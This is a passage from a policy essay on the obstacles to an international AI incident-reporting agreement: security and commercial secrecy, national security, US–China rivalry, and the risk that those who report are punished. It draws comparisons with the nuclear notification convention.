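Companies worry that incident reports would reveal how their models work or teach attackers how to break them. The second worry is sound for some incidents. A report that explains how someone tricked a model into helping with a weapon is itself dangerous, and software companies usually fix a security flaw before they describe it. Wong's proposal therefore allows for security and commercial sensitivities.

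A warning can be much shorter than an explanation. To protect patients, other governments need to know that the assistant gave a wrong dose on particular dates and that users should call a doctor. None of that is a trade secret. The nuclear notification convention also separates the warning from the explanation. If an AI scheme demanded a full technical account first, companies would have a good reason to delay.

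### National security

Governments keep some incidents secret. If an army's AI system failed, or a spy agency caught a foreign state using one, officials would not want to report it to many other governments. Gomez and colleagues include defence in their scope but expect existing security channels to handle such cases in practice. This is realistic, and a scheme for civilian incidents loses little if they are handled that way. Cases in between are harder, such as a commercial coding tool that state hackers have used against other countries' infrastructure. When the company detects the attack, the victims would want to know immediately, but the intelligence service would want to watch the attackers a little longer. The nuclear convention lets states choose whether to report accidents outside its list, and an AI agreement might have to start with similar voluntary reporting for these cases.

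### Rivalry

A country that admits an incident reveals to its competitors that its leading company has a problem. Chatham House describes the United States and China as competing for technological supremacy, and other countries as relying on AI for growth. Britain, which now proposes an agreement, has put innovation ahead of regulation. Rivals may also suspect that a safety scheme is a way to inspect their technology.

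This explains why the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, are missing from the Paris list. They still agreed on a channel with each other because a misunderstanding could hurt both, whether or not they trust each other. Smaller states have no such leverage over either country. Their best course is probably to begin by sharing reports from users among themselves, which American and Chinese companies cannot prevent. Any company that wants to sell in those states would then have some reason to join, if only to correct errors in the reports.

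### Punishing those who report

Reporting can lead to investigations of a company, as it did for OpenAI, and to travel bans on a country, as it did for South Africa. If a government reported a fault in a national company's AI, neighbouring countries could block the service and keep it blocked. The experts gathered by The Future Society could not agree on whether disclosure should trigger automatic consequences or only add to the evidence.

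Complete protection would be unfair to the families in Lyon and Nairobi, who need the facts to bring claims. Under a workable compromise, a court could not use the company's early warning as an admission, but the logs, test results and messages would remain available to investigators. A company that hid an incident would face a much heavier penalty than one that reported it. Singapore's pilot avoids part of the problem because a hospital that reports a poisoned patient has usually done nothing wrong, but a hospital whose staff had relied on the assistant would be reporting its own mistake.
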